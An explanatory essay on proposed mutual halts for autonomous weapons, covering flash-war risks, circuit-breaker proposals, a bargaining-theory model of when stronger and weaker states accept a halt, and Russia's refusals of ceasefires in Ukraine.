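# How unequal military power shapes what rivals want from a mutual weapons halt

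## What is a mutual weapons halt, and what makes one rival stronger?

A mutual weapons halt, or mutual halt, is an agreed signal or condition that makes both rivals' weapons stop attacking, either for a set time or until the halt is lifted. So far it is only a proposal. It concerns autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radar emissions after launch and dives onto the source. When two fleets of such weapons meet, fighting could start and spread before anyone on either side understands what is happening. A halt built into the weapons is one way to stop the fighting.

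Rivals are seldom equal, and a pause usually favors one of them. It can halt a winning army's momentum or lock in its lead, and it can give a losing army the time it needs or make its losses permanent. Whether two states establish a halt depends on which of them wants one, which depends on exactly what the halt does and what "stronger" means.

A mutual weapons halt resembles several more familiar arrangements, including a ceasefire, in which people agree to stop fighting and then carry out the agreement. A ceasefire order has to travel down a chain of command, and it may not reach autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz make this point in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Militaries want drones that keep operating when the radio link fails, but nobody can recall a drone without that link, so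 fighting might continue after both governments want it to end. The study cites the Battle of New Orleans as a precedent, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace because the news travelled slowly. A mutual halt differs from a ceasefire because it works inside the weapon and can take effect before anyone has decided to make peace.

An arms limit restricts which weapons a state may have. A halt leaves every weapon in service and only interrupts its use.

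A side can also build an off switch into its own weapons. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted the principle that its AI systems must be "governable", meaning that operators can disengage or deactivate one that behaves in unintended ways. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) recommends the same for cyber weapons, along with central control over them. The rival cannot trigger this kind of switch, may not know it exists, and has no promise that anyone will use it. Under a mutual halt, each side makes a large concession to its enemy by letting its own weapons obey a signal that the other side can also send, or a condition that neither side controls alone.

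### One exchange, step by step

Two invented states, Blue and Red, fly armed drones over a strait they both claim. Each has programmed its drones never to fire first.

At noon, a Blue drone patrol crosses paths with a Red one. Blue's software mistakes a glint of sunlight on a Red wing for a missile launch, and a Blue drone fires back. Red's drones, now actually under attack, shoot at the attacker and send its position to every Red aircraft in range. Blue's fleet does the same. After forty seconds, sixty aircraft have joined the fight, and the duty officers in both headquarters are still reading the first alert.

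The two governments have agreed on a tripwire of fifty shots within one minute. When either fleet's software counts the fiftieth, it broadcasts a coded message that drones on both sides can verify. Every drone that receives the message stops attacking and circles or turns for home, with its cameras and radar still running.

Some attacks continue after the stop. Missiles already in the air still arrive, and three Red drones in a heavily jammed area don't receive the signal to stop, so they keep attacking. Red could have given its drones a backup rule to stop attacking if they lose contact, but then Blue could disarm them just by jamming them.

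The halt lasts thirty minutes. Officials on both sides use the time to talk, work out that the first shot was a mistake, and decide whether to release the drones to normal patrols or extend the halt. If they do nothing, the halt expires and the weapons may attack again. During the halt, both sides can recharge, reload and move fresh aircraft forward, because it forbids only attacks.

### Flash wars and the flash crash

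The fight over the strait is a small flash war, which is fighting that starts or grows because automated systems react to each other faster than people can step in. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the danger as a spiral of attack and counter-attack that begins with an error, and compares it with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

On 6 May of that year the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by about 9 percent, most of it within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, recounts the episode and puts the losses at roughly $1 trillion. The fall began with one large sale of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, another share index. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, reacted to the falling price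 and then to one another, rapidly trading the contracts back and forth. Each reaction could make sense for the trader running the program, but together they drove the price down. Human investors who saw the fall sold part of their own holdings, which pushed prices lower. The market recovered quickly.

At the time of the flash crash, American exchanges already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when a whole index moves too far too fast. The New York Stock Exchange had introduced them after the crash of 1987. They proved too coarse in the flash crash, so markets added breakers for individual stocks. Trading in a share now pauses briefly when its price lurches, which gives people time to look at what happened.

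Brown, Gould and Hamilton want something similar for war. They would measure escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the front and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would then require every military AI system to carry a breaker that trips when this measure climbs too quickly. Offensive action would pause or shrink, while surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. They recognise that an aggressor might stay just under the threshold and still achieve its aims. They reply that the measure should also detect subtler aggression, that defenders might keep a right to respond in proportion, and that a defender's short-term defeat is better than a wider war, which is a lot to expect a defender to accept.

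A stock exchange runs the system on which everyone trades, so it can stop all traders at once, including those who would profit from continuing. The comparison with a weapons halt fails here, because nobody has that kind of control over two states. The article concedes this and offers the treaty as a substitute. But each state would still install its own circuit breakers, and could secretly install ones that never trip. A weapons halt therefore depends on each state choosing to stop, even one that would gain from fighting on, whereas a trading halt does not depend on what traders want.

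A weapons halt also differs from a trading halt in smaller ways. An army can dig in and rearm during a halt, whereas no trader can improve a position in a halted share on that exchange. Share prices can also recover within the hour, while a navy cannot replace sunken ships that quickly.

### What has come of the proposals

The "international autonomous incidents agreement" in the CNAS study is the nearest thing to a mutual halt that diplomats could recognise. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their warships and set up regular consultations. Scharre and Horowitz would write similar rules for autonomous craft. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would have a way to resolve incidents, possibly a hotline. Scharre and Horowitz also consider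 paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and zones that autonomous systems may not enter.

One of the study's suggestions is a "shoot-second posture", under which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires on them. According to the study, this could be stable if every state adopted it. A rule about behaviour is easier to check than a limit on software, because outsiders can watch what a drone does but cannot inspect its code. A mutual halt would have the same advantage, since both sides can see whether the shooting has stopped.

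However, a shoot-second rule does not stop a fight that has already started. Both fleets over the strait were following the rule, and after Blue's false alarm it guaranteed that Red would fire back. Elsewhere, in a passage that Leys quotes, Scharre similarly warns that a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could still fire when humans wished it hadn't.

All of these are confidence-building measures, steps such as notification and monitoring that make accidental war less likely without taking weapons away. Their record is mixed. The 1972 agreement is widely seen as a success. The United States and China signed agreements on naval and air encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. India and China still clashed in the Himalayas in 2020 despite border measures, although both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with earlier agreements. States also break rules when they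 gain an advantage by doing so. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow the old law on capturing ships, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

Two less official proposals come closer to the mechanism of a halt. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) lists switching rules for lethal autonomous weapons, including one under which the weapon keeps tracking a target that has indicated surrender but does not attack it. An enemy can therefore stop the weapon, but only by surrendering. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) outlines "active shields", technical constraints that would physically prevent a state from using its own AI-derived weapons for a first strike. It describes American agreement to such devices as very unlikely today.

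The incidents agreement still has advocates. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) urged states to adopt one before the first serious accident. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposed several of its parts in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange between American and Chinese experts that opens with an essay by Sisson. His proposals include notice of drone-swarm exercises, standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system causes unintended effects, and a pledge that a human will authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between the two militaries.

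Governments have moved more slowly. In February 2026, the US and China declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI (Capacity, *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, 2026). In September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Associated Press, in ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). By mid-November, they were still negotiating the memorandum, and disagreements inside the US administration were slowing it, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

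A few days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The September dialogue and incident channel are not a halt. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes them as confidence-building, with no verification or enforcement and no effect on the balance of AI power. As far as public reporting goes, no state has adopted an autonomous incidents agreement or given a rival a signal that its own weapons will obey. A channel between capitals is useful when leaders have minutes to decide, but the drones over the strait needed forty seconds.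 American and Chinese experts warn about that margin of minutes in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### Four ways to be stronger

Military advantage comes in at least four kinds, and a state can lead in one while trailing in another, so there may be no single answer to whether Blue or Red is stronger.

The simplest measure of strength is the size of each side's forces. Blue owns 3,000 armed drones and Red owns 1,000. This kind of count is the easiest to put into an arms treaty, but it can be misleading about a particular fight. If Blue has spread its drones over four seas, Red may well have more of them over the strait.

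Which rival is gaining now is a separate question from which is stronger. Suppose Red has the smaller fleet but has seized two islets in the past week, and Blue's patrols are falling back. A halt at noon would leave Red holding the islets for half an hour, or much longer if the two governments keep extending it.

Which state recovers more during a halt depends heavily on how long the halt lasts, which complicates any calculation of who gains from one. Over thirty minutes, distance to base matters most. Red's airfields are 40 kilometres away and Blue's are 600, so Red's drones can return with full magazines while Blue's are still flying home. Over six months, factory output matters more, and Blue builds 400 drones a month to Red's 50.

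The last kind is speed of decision and attack. Blue's software picks a new target in a tenth of a second and Red's takes two seconds, so once fighting is under way, Blue's drones can fire first. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article treats speed as a crucial tactical advantage in war, as it is in trading. It is also the advantage most closely tied to flash wars, and Blue cannot use it to attack while a halt is in force. A rule that a person must approve every attack would also shrink Blue's lead, because Blue's officers don't read alerts twenty times faster than Red's. It is unclear from Bessent's account whether the Shenzhen understanding amounts to such a rule, because he spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions", which need not mean that a person approves each shot.

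## How can each side work out whether a halt leaves it better off?

Blue and Red each have to compare what they expect from a halt with their fallback value, which is what they expect to end up with, after costs, if there is no halt and the fighting goes on. A side should accept a halt that it expects to be worth more than its fallback value and refuse one that it expects to be worth less.

Political scientists have a theory for this kind of comparison, called the bargaining theory of war. They used to explain wars mainly by what the winner hoped to gain. Since the mid-1990s, the field has largely come to see war as a failed negotiation that leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have reached without fighting. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes the theory as well established and notes that it has replaced the older view in widely used textbooks.

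### Why a deal should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is expensive. Two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for it, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth an average of $30 to each, the $50 they can expect to win minus the $20 they pay. Both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting would use up $40 that the two could otherwise keep.

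Unequal strength shifts the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but doesn't shrink it. If one player has an 80 percent chance of winning, a fight is worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other, so both do better with any split that gives the stronger player between $60 and $100. In general, if A has probability p of winning, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Lake and Wan conclude that power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war.

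Fearon's result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling on war and that they can divide the prize at any point. A throne or a holy site seems impossible to divide this way. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or other issues to balance the deal, take turns, or draw lots, as mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a war over something indivisible is already a lottery, but one that does great damage, so both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds. They fight instead because the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize.

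Fearon's result means that some division is better for both sides than fighting. A mutual halt is more rigid than the deals in his theory because it offers only one division, the one on the ground when the weapons stop. That division may not be one that both sides prefer to fighting.

### Why the deal can fail

Fearon finds two main reasons why leaders who calculate sensibly might still fight.

One is hidden information. If both people in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than they are, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia made no real compromises over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan had much better intelligence about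 Russian forces in the region, and its army was better than most outsiders knew. Japan's leaders couldn't just announce this, because Russia would have dismissed it as a boast, and explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain from breaking it and no court can hold a state to its word. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

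A declining state has a similar problem with a rising rival. The rival may offer generous terms now, but once it is stronger it will press for terms that favor it more. Fearon stresses that the declining state may go to war early because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. Territory can cause the same problem when it is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more, and the Winter War followed.

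Powell shows that all of these cases share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both states care a great deal about the future. A state will fight now if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold is 25 percentage points. The state would accept a fall in its chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent, but would fight to avoid a fall from 60 to 30 percent.

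The same threshold applies to first strikes, where the shift comes from waiting. A state that holds its fire lets its rival strike first, and bargaining breaks down if the difference between its chances of winning when it strikes first and when it is struck first exceeds d/(1 − d). The threshold also applies to strategic ground, such as a mountain pass, if giving it up would suddenly reduce a state's chances of winning by that much.

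A mutual halt can produce shifts of this kind, because both sides can rearm while it lasts.

In *The Armed Peace*, a draft paper, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) point out a gap in this account. If wars happen because rivals can't trust each other's promises, it is odd that so many wars end with a promise. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. In their model, the rivals fight a series of battles that use up resources, and a surprise attack gives a large advantage in the next battle. Eventually so little is left to capture that a surprise attack is no longer worthwhile and an agreement can hold, though by then the rivals may have lost more than the prize was worth.

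That answer depends heavily on how the model treats surprise, a point that *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007), also a draft, raises against an earlier version. If it is right, early halts are harder to sustain, because the gain from breaking a halt is greatest in the first minute of a war.

### What the sides learn by fighting

Fighting itself might solve the problem of hidden information. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models two rivals who take turns making offers. After each rejected offer, they fight a battle over one military objective, and a side that takes all the objectives wins the war outright. One rival doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong.

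The uninformed side learns from battles and from its opponent's offers and refusals. Nobody can fake the result of a battle, but luck affects it, so it is an imprecise sign of strength. Offers and refusals can reveal more, although a weak opponent can imitate a strong one for a while by refusing a reasonable offer and accepting another battle. Once the rivals' expectations are close enough, they would learn too little from another battle to justify fighting it, so they settle. Slantchev calls this the principle of convergence. The two sides need to agree on roughly how likely each outcome is, not on who would win. If they know each other's strength from the start, they settle without fighting.

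In a correction with the same title as the original paper, *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2006) withdrew the proof of the paper's central result after a reader found a mistake. In the original proof, opponents of different strength revealed themselves step by step. The corrected version shows that this is harder to achieve, and that patient opponents, weak and strong alike, may make demands they know the other side will reject. Slantchev maintains that the main conclusions still hold.

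Other models cast more doubt on steady convergence. In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, Langlois and Langlois (2011) let the rivals make offers at any moment instead of in turns. The rivals then hold to extreme demands until much of the war is over, rather than conceding gradually.

Fearon's 2007 draft suggests that a side might avoid serious talks because accepting a modest offer reveals weakness, and an opponent who isn't bound by the offer can then replace it with a worse one. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, a 2021 draft by Fearon and Jin, this fear leads to long periods of fighting with no serious offers, followed by a sudden move to a settlement. Citing Min and others, they say that real wars look much more like this than like constant haggling.

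More information can also make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain that they couldn't satisfy him.

A side that asks for a halt in the middle of a fight may reveal the same thing as a side that accepts a modest offer. The tripwire of fifty shots over the strait avoids this because neither Blue nor Red has to ask. But it also stops the battle before they have learned much from it. If they disagree about who would have won, they may still disagree when the halt expires.

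### A small model of the choice

The model below applies the bargaining theory to a mutual halt. It is an original illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Side A, the stronger, and side B are fighting over a prize worth 1, such as the strait and its islets. When the halt begins, A holds a share q of the prize and B holds the rest. If the fighting continued, A would win everything with probability p, and otherwise B would. Continued fighting would also impose losses of a on A and b on B, in the same units as the prize. A's fallback value is therefore p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b.

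The halt has a chance r of collapsing. If it does, the two sides fight to the end at the same costs as before, and A wins with chance p′, which can differ from p because both sides have had time to reload, rearm or dig in. If the halt holds, each side keeps what it has.

Let H be the share of the prize that A can expect under the halt, before costs:

H = (1 − r)q + r·p′

Each side suffers war losses only if the halt collapses, so the halt is worth H − ra to A and 1 − H − rb to B. Each side compares its value from the halt with its fallback value.

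A accepts if H − ra ≥ p − a, which means H ≥ p − (1 − r)a.

B accepts if 1 − H − rb ≥ 1 − p − b, which means H ≤ p + (1 − r)b.

So both accept only if

p − (1 − r)a ≤ H ≤ p + (1 − r)b.

If the halt is certain to hold, r is zero and the range is the same as Fearon's. The range narrows as r rises, because a halt saves the cost of a war only if it lasts. If the halt is certain to collapse, it saves neither side that cost, and both accept only if the pause leaves their odds of winning unchanged.

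Let p = 0.8, a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and r = 0.5. A's fallback value is 0.7. B's is zero, because its cost of fighting on equals the value of its one-in-five chance of winning. Both sides accept only if H is between 0.75 and 0.90. The fifth case raises A's cost to 0.3, which lowers the bottom of that range.

| Case | q | p′ | a | H | Range for H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A is still advancing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 to 0.90 | A refuses |
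| 2. A already holds what it could expect to win | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.90 | Both accept |
| 3. B rearms during the pause | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.75 to 0.90 | A refuses |
| 4. A rearms during the pause | 0.85 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.90 | B refuses |
| 5. Case 1, but war costs A more | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.90 | Both accept |

In case 1, A is winning but has taken only 60 percent of the prize. A halt that freezes the front line is worth 0.65 to A, slightly less than the 0.70 it expects from fighting on. B would much prefer the halt, since it would get 0.20 instead of nothing. B could persuade A to accept a deal by also handing over a tenth of the prize, which would leave both sides better off than fighting on.

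In case 2, the front line now matches each side's odds of winning. A gains 0.05 from the halt and B gains 0.10. The combined gain of 0.15 is half the total cost of the war, because they have an even chance of avoiding that cost.

Case 3 starts from the same front line, but A expects B to use the pause to rearm, which would cut A's chance of winning to 65 percent, below the 70 percent A would tolerate. B might sincerely offer not to rearm, but the commitment problem arises again, because B would gain from rearming once the shooting had stopped and A therefore has little reason to believe the offer.

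Case 4 reverses the roles. A holds slightly more and would use the pause to make its victory certain. B's fallback value is zero, and the halt is worth even less to it, −0.025, because B would keep 15 percent of the prize if the halt held but would suffer the losses of a war it had no chance of winning if the halt collapsed.

Case 5 has the same front line as case 1, and A likes it no better. But war would now do A three times as much harm, so A's fallback value drops to 0.50 and the halt is worth 0.55. A therefore accepts the halt.

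Dividing the acceptance condition by 1 − r and rearranging it makes the pattern easier to see:

−a ≤ (q − p) + [r/(1 − r)]·(p′ − p) ≤ b

The term q − p is what A holds minus what it could expect to win. The term p′ − p is the change in A's chances during the pause, and it matters more when the halt is likely to collapse. A's strength, p, matters only relative to q and p′.

Inequality alone therefore does not block a halt. A side with a 95 percent chance of winning can accept one if it already holds about 95 percent of the prize and the pause won't change much. Evenly matched rivals can still fail to agree. If p is 0.5 but A has just lost ground and holds only 0.3 of the prize, A has 0.2 less than it could expect to win by fighting. That gap is larger than its losses from the war would be, so A fights on.

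The four kinds of strength that Blue and Red might have correspond to different parts of the model. Numbers and speed both raise a side's chance of winning. Momentum appears as a gap between q and p, because a side that is advancing usually holds less than it can expect to win. Recovery during a halt can raise or lower p′. Red gains from a thirty-minute halt because its airfields are nearby, as in case 3, while Blue gains from a six-month halt because its factories are larger, as in case 4. The same two rivals could therefore swap positions on a halt just because someone proposed a longer one.

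### What the model leaves out

Real rivals often disagree about the odds, unlike the two sides in the model. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent, B puts A's chance at 40 percent, and neither expects the pause to change anything. With the original costs, A will accept a halt only if it holds at least 0.7 of the prize, and B only if A holds no more than 0.6, so no front line suits both. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than a + b. Either side can also misjudge the other's costs and so be surprised when the other refuses a halt.

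Leaders may not correct such errors the way the theory expects. If they did, a rival's firm stand in a crisis should sometimes make them think they are less likely to win. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight. Lake and Wan identify doubts about leaders' rationality as the major challenge to the theory.

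The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell describes a state with two factions, where the one in power is more likely to stay there after a victory than after a settlement. Its leaders may prefer to fight even if the country as a whole would do better with a deal. This is more likely when victory is likely, war would bring few losses and holding office is valuable. The first two conditions tend to hold more often for the stronger side, so A's leaders might refuse a halt that A should accept under the model.

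The model also leaves out other states, including allies. It can handle an ally that sends weapons during a pause by changing p′, but it doesn't capture how a halt affects a government's reputation. Fearon notes that a state may fight a costly or even hopeless war to show others that it is hard to push around, and mentions American intervention in Korea and Vietnam as a possible example. A government that accepts a poor halt in one dispute might face tougher demands in the next, and H doesn't include that risk.

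The model includes no expense for maintaining a halt, although both sides would have to stay armed and alert in case it collapsed. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ready indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union would push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. If a halt is expensive to guard, each side should subtract that expense from the halt's value, and some otherwise acceptable halts would no longer be acceptable.

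The bargaining theory is about leaders who choose whether to fight. In a flash war they would have no time to choose, and the three jammed Red drones over the strait would keep fighting whatever they decided. The model counts every collapse toward r, whether a government ordered an attack or an antenna failed. Blue's officers would find it hard to tell which had happened, and while they tried, the drones would still be shooting at aircraft under orders not to shoot back.

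## Why would the stronger side refuse a halt?

A stronger side refuses a halt when it expects to gain more by fighting on than by stopping. A halt may stop its advance, give the rival time to rearm, or ease the pressure on the rival in negotiations. It may also cancel a lead in speed that took years to build. If the weaker side can call a halt at will, it may do so whenever it is losing.

Russia's war in Ukraine is the best recent test of these reasons, because Russia, which most people would call the stronger side, has turned down several ceasefires and explained why. But none of them was a mutual weapons halt, and most would have lasted only weeks, so the war tests some of the reasons better than others.

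### Lost momentum

An attacker that has just broken through a line gains most in the next hours or days, while the defender's units are scattered and its reserves are still on the road. If the attacker pauses, it gives up the ground it would have taken in that time and faces new trenches, minefields and fresh troops when fighting resumes.

Russia was in roughly this position in March 2025. On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for an immediate 30-day ceasefire, provided that Russia did too. The ceasefire would have stopped fighting along the whole front line and attacks by air and sea, and the two sides could have extended it. On 13 March Russia announced that it had retaken Sudzha, the largest town that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region.

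Vladimir Putin told a press conference the same day that he agreed with the idea of a ceasefire, but then raised objections. He said Russian troops were advancing almost everywhere. He claimed that the Ukrainian troops in Kursk were cut off, and asked whether they were supposed to walk out without a fight. He also asked who would decide which side had broken a ceasefire along 2,000 kilometres of front, and whether Ukraine would use the 30 days to mobilise, train and receive weapons. He added that any ceasefire had to lead to a lasting peace and remove the war's original causes.

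Russia's momentum explains its refusal well. Ukraine denied that its troops were surrounded, but they were retreating. A ceasefire that week would have left Ukraine with a strip of Russian territory to trade, and within weeks Ukraine had lost nearly all of that territory.

It explains the later ones less well, because the Russian advance has been so slow that a month's halt would forgo little ground. Russian forces took most of Kostiantynivka, a city in the Donetsk region, in the summer of 2026 after months of bombing. They have since tried many times to capture even the settlement next to it and failed, according to *Putin wants to repeat the Oleshky humanitarian mission in occupied Kostiantynivka* (2026), an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

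Russia may still expect to end up with more than it holds now. NV's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* summarises a New York Times report on Western intelligence assessments, which suggest that Putin hopes either to advance farther in the east or to break Ukrainian resistance with strikes on Kyiv. His stated aims also go beyond the front line. Xinhua's *Putin proposes humanitarian mission in eastern Ukraine during talks with U.S. envoys* (2026) reports that on 12 November he said Russia would recognise "only the state border" as the dividing line. Since Russia claims to have annexed regions that its army does not fully control, a freeze would leave it with less than it claims, though its claims may be more than it could win by fighting.

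### Time for the rival to rearm

Russian officials most often object that a halt would give Ukraine time to rearm. On 9 November 2026 Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that Russia would not accept a "freeze" that preserved threats to its security. He accused Ukraine and its backers of wanting temporary ceasefires for energy, food supplies, airspace and shipping instead of a full settlement. According to Xinhua's *Russia rejects "freeze" in Ukraine conflict without addressing security concerns* (2026), he said these ceasefires would give Ukraine time to replace its losses, regroup and rearm.

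Russia's argument that a ceasefire would give Ukraine time to rearm has some basis. The joint statement that announced the Jeddah ceasefire proposal also restored American military aid and intelligence sharing, which Washington had suspended about a week before. Russian officials also point to the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which failed to end the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine. Angela Merkel, who helped negotiate them as German chancellor, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* in December 2022 that the 2014 agreement had been an attempt to give Ukraine time, and that Ukraine had used that time to become stronger.

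Ukraine replies that Russia used the same years to prepare, and then invaded. A pause lets both sides recover, so the objection holds only if the rival would recover more. It isn't obvious that Ukraine would. Western officials say Russia has suffered heavy losses, is struggling to mobilise men and has an unstable economy, so its army could also benefit from a pause.

Russia could have met its own objection by proposing that neither side rearm during a ceasefire, but its terms restricted only Ukraine. After a call between Putin and Donald Trump on 18 March 2025, the Kremlin demanded a complete end to foreign military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. At talks in Istanbul that June, Russia offered two routes to a ceasefire. One required Ukraine to withdraw from the four regions that Russia claims. The other required Ukraine to stop mobilising and start demobilising, with no matching duty for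 Russia. These last terms would let only the stronger side prepare for further fighting, as in case 4 of the model, where B refuses.

Putin's question about who would police the ceasefire was also reasonable, but he has ruled out foreign peacekeepers. He rejected them again in November 2026, saying their presence would amount to continuing the war, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Putin descarta ceder em suas exigências sobre Ucrânia, mas oferece trégua limitada* (2026). Russia sees troops from NATO countries as a threat in themselves, so his refusal doesn't prove it would also reject unarmed or neutral monitors.

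### Lost bargaining pressure

Bombing a power station makes the war more painful for the other side without taking any territory, and that side may then accept worse terms to end the war.

In the model, a limited truce can weaken that pressure. Suppose the two sides are negotiating a settlement that both expect to last, with A's chance of victory still 0.8, its cost of war 0.1 and B's cost 0.2. Both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.70 and 1.00 of the prize to fighting. If a truce on some kinds of strikes cuts both costs to 0.05 while the rest of the war continues, that range shrinks to between 0.75 and 0.85. If the two usually settle in the middle, A's share drops from 0.85 to 0.80, although the truce also spares A some damage. If the truce had cut only A's cost, A's share would have risen to 0.875. A should therefore care a great deal about which targets a truce protects.

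On 11 October 2026, Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an immediate "energy ceasefire" (AFP's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to 'energy ceasefire'*). He had also criticised Ukraine for hitting Russian oil refineries (RFE/RL's *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets*). Volodymyr Zelenskyy knew of no deal but was willing to have one, saying "if Moscow agrees, so do we" (The National's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to 'energy ceasefire'*, 2026).

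It was unclear what the truce would cover. Trump spoke of energy in general, but according to *В США раскрыли подробности заявления Трампа* (2026), from the Russian site Lenta.ru, Axios reported that he meant a possible deal for both sides to stop attacking oil refineries. A truce limited to refineries would mainly help Russia, a large fuel exporter with far more refineries to protect, while one that included power plants would mainly help Ukraine, with winter a few weeks away.

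Russia carried out heavy strikes on Ukrainian energy infrastructure that same night, and its officials confirmed that no ceasefire existed. NV's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* relays an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank strongly critical of the Kremlin. The institute concluded that Russia wanted to keep maximum pressure on Ukraine before winter. It also cited a prominent Russian military blogger, who argued that a truce on power plants would deprive Russia of its main leverage, because strikes on airfields and factories put far less pressure on Ukraine. The blogger doesn't speak for the government, but he was explaining the refusal to Russian readers who already supported it, so he had less reason than a diplomat to disguise the reasons for it.

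Russia may also have seen little need to give up its own strikes to protect its refineries. Aleksey Zhuravlyov, a senior member of the Russian parliament's defence committee, blamed the world's fuel shortage on instability in the Middle East and played down the Ukrainian strikes. Russia had given up no strikes to get Trump's temporary waiver of sanctions on its diesel exports, which Zhuravlyov welcomed as a "major victory for Russia".

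### A halt whenever the weaker side is losing

The stronger side may refuse a mutual halt because accepting it could mean agreeing in advance to every halt its rival ever calls. In an ordinary war, it can accept or reject each ceasefire separately.

Suppose either fleet over the strait can signal a halt whenever it likes. Red lands troops on an islet at dawn and signals just as Blue's drones arrive. The drones circle for half an hour while Red's soldiers dig in. When the halt expires, Red can fight from a better position or signal again. It could call a halt in any battle it was losing. If Red lost ten drones in the first minute of each fight and then called a halt, it could replace them from nearby airfields. Blue would have to win about a hundred fights to use up Red's 1,000 drones.

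Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on 12 October that Zelenskyy wanted a ceasefire only to rebuild his forces and "has not earned a respite on the battlefield". On the same day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, rejected Zelenskyy's proposal of a 60-day ceasefire so that Ukraine could hold elections, which its law forbids under martial law. Peskov said Putin would stop strikes only on voting day. The Institute for the Study of War called that offer unserious, and it is hard to see how parties could campaign or officials could prepare polling stations if bombardment continued until the night before. But Ukraine could also use 60 days to train recruits and build fortifications, so Lavrov's objection has some merit.

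However, Ukraine's requests for a halt do not closely follow its position on the battlefield. It accepted a general ceasefire in March 2025, while it was retreating in Kursk, but it was still calling for a freeze in October 2026, when the Russian advance was slow (AP, *US Envoy Witkoff Meets Putin as Trump Pushes Ukraine for Peace Deal*, 2026). A side that only wanted to escape defeats would ask for pauses when it was losing and let them lapse afterwards.

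Russia also calls truces when they suit it. In May 2025 it declared a three-day truce around the annual Victory Day parade in Moscow, when a drone attack on the capital would have been especially embarrassing. Zelenskyy dismissed it as theatre and repeated his proposal for a 30-day truce.

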